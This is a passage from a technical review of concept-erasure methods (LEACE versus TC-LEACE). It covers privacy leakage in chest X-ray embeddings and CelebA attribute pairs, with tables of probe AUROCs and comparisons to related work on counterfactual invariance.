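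so the better the output predicts the task, the better a linear model can predict the concept too. TC-LEACE is therefore the wrong choice if even the inference from the task label is unacceptable. It also offers no guarantee against nonlinear predictors.

### The chest X-ray test

For CANDID-PTX, He and colleagues used vectors from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. They used separate groups of patients to fit the removal maps, train the attackers and test the attackers. The conditional AUROC measures how well an attacker given the diagnosis can detect a tube among images with the same diagnosis. It averages the AUROCs for the two diagnoses, weighted by the number of pairs compared. Except in the row for linear attackers, each attack figure comes from a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

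| AUROC | No removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, conditional | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, conditional, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE passes two common audits here. A linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the map, and the attacker without the diagnosis scores 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. Yet the conditional AUROC is 0.771, so the vectors still contain considerable information about which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube. In an audit that ignored the diagnosis, TC-LEACE would also wrongly appear to leak more than LEACE (0.857 against 0.804), although their conditional scores are almost the same.

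TC-LEACE's main benefit was a more accurate linear diagnosis. LEACE lowered the diagnosis AUROC by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042. About 73% of LEACE's loss came from pairs of images that differed in both the diagnosis and the presence of a tube. LEACE equalises the average score of images with and without a tube, so it has to lower the scores of treated patients relative to those of untreated patients with the same diagnosis. This makes it harder to tell a treated collapsed lung from an image with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube, and such pairs make up 39% of all comparisons.

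To estimate this loss, He and colleagues assume that the scores are normally distributed with the same variance in all four groups. If the diagnoses are Δ standard deviations apart within each tube group, the AUROC for these pairs is Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2), compared with Φ(Δ/√2) if the scores depended only on the diagnosis. With Δ = 2 and β = 0.77, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.63. The pairs that go against the association become easier to tell apart, but they are only 0.6% of the comparisons. This method uses only the vectors before removal and predicted a loss of 0.146 from the pairs that differ in both respects. The measured loss was 0.128.

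Part of what LEACE removed may have been the shortcut of inferring a collapsed lung from a tube, which classifiers shouldn't use anyway. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on images without a tube (0.854 against 0.808), so it preserved more than the shortcut.

TC-LEACE did less well on privacy. It targets conditional leakage, but on new patients it reduced that leakage no more than LEACE did, and the linear attacker did slightly better against TC-LEACE than against LEACE. With two other networks, TC-LEACE's conditional AUROC was higher than LEACE's by 0.025 and 0.023. These differences are within the margin of 0.0785 that He and colleagues had set from the noise level of the attack, but that margin is wide. They attribute the weak protection from linear attackers to the small number of images that show a tube but no collapsed lung. TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions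 from only about 100 such images.

A follow-up test supports this explanation. With the maps fitted on the same vectors that the hospital would release, linear attackers scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The neural network's conditional AUROC also fell further with TC-LEACE, to 0.655 compared with 0.740 with LEACE. A nonlinear attacker could still recover some information after TC-LEACE.

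One existing defence increased conditional leakage, raising the neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. It uses each image's true tube label to subtract the average difference between images with and without a tube. For a single binary concept, this is the same edit as Oracle LEACE. The average difference is partly due to diagnosis, so subtracting it overcorrects among patients with the same diagnosis.

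### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

The X-ray evidence comes from one pair of labels in one dataset, and He and colleagues had explored that data before they fixed their hypotheses. They also tested four image networks on 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, such as smiling as the task and high cheekbones as the concept. These attributes stand in for sensitive ones. They set aside 80% of the people in CelebA until the main experiment. |β| ranges from 0 to 0.684.

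After LEACE, the average conditional AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the network. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage, measured as AUROC minus 0.5. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear. With vectors from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, linear attackers who knew the task label scored only 0.579 on average. Their score rose to 0.619 for the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations, as expected from the covariance argument.

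He and colleagues predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce the linear task loss from pairs that differ in both attributes, without increasing conditional leakage by more than a set margin. Leakage was slightly lower than with LEACE, and the task loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007. However, the hypothesis failed because the reduction in task loss was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing 12 hypotheses (corrected p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109). The test was also flawed, because only 356 of its 1,000 resamples met the minimum group sizes.

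The result depended on how strongly the labels were associated. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss. In the least associated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can delete two directions instead of one. The evidence supports using TC-LEACE for strongly associated labels, but not as a general replacement for LEACE. He and colleagues studied only binary labels and linear removal methods, and they do not offer a nonlinear method for conditional leakage.

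### Two responses to correlation

The choice between overall and within-class removal can also depend on how the data arose. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) consider predictors whose output would stay the same if only the concept in the input changed. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's star rating shapes a film review, the output must be independent of the concept, such as the film's genre, within each label. If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the output must be independent of the concept overall, provided data selection doesn't link the concept to the label. Enforcing the wrong condition can discard more information than necessary.

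He et al. handle correlation by conditioning on a named task label. Their approach addresses what a recipient can learn about the concept from the vector beyond what the task already reveals. Guerner et al. instead make the two components of the representation independent by construction, in the counterfactual distribution q, to identify which part of the representation determines the concept value of the next word. This requires the model's own output layer but no task label, and it doesn't measure what a newly trained classifier could recover.

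A projection can remove a concept by one of these standards and fail by the other. In the earlier example, where x₁ = A + C and x₂ = A, this happens if the task label is the verb A. The orthogonal projection that fails three of Guerner and colleagues' four criteria leaks nothing about number once the verb is known, while the projection that passes all four lets anyone who knows the verb work out its number.

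Conditioning on the task label also cannot show whether a concept was removed if the label determines the concept, as the verb determines its number in the two-word model. Conditional leakage is then zero for every projection, even the identity map, which removes nothing. The erasure criterion still distinguishes the identity map from a projection that deletes the number axis.
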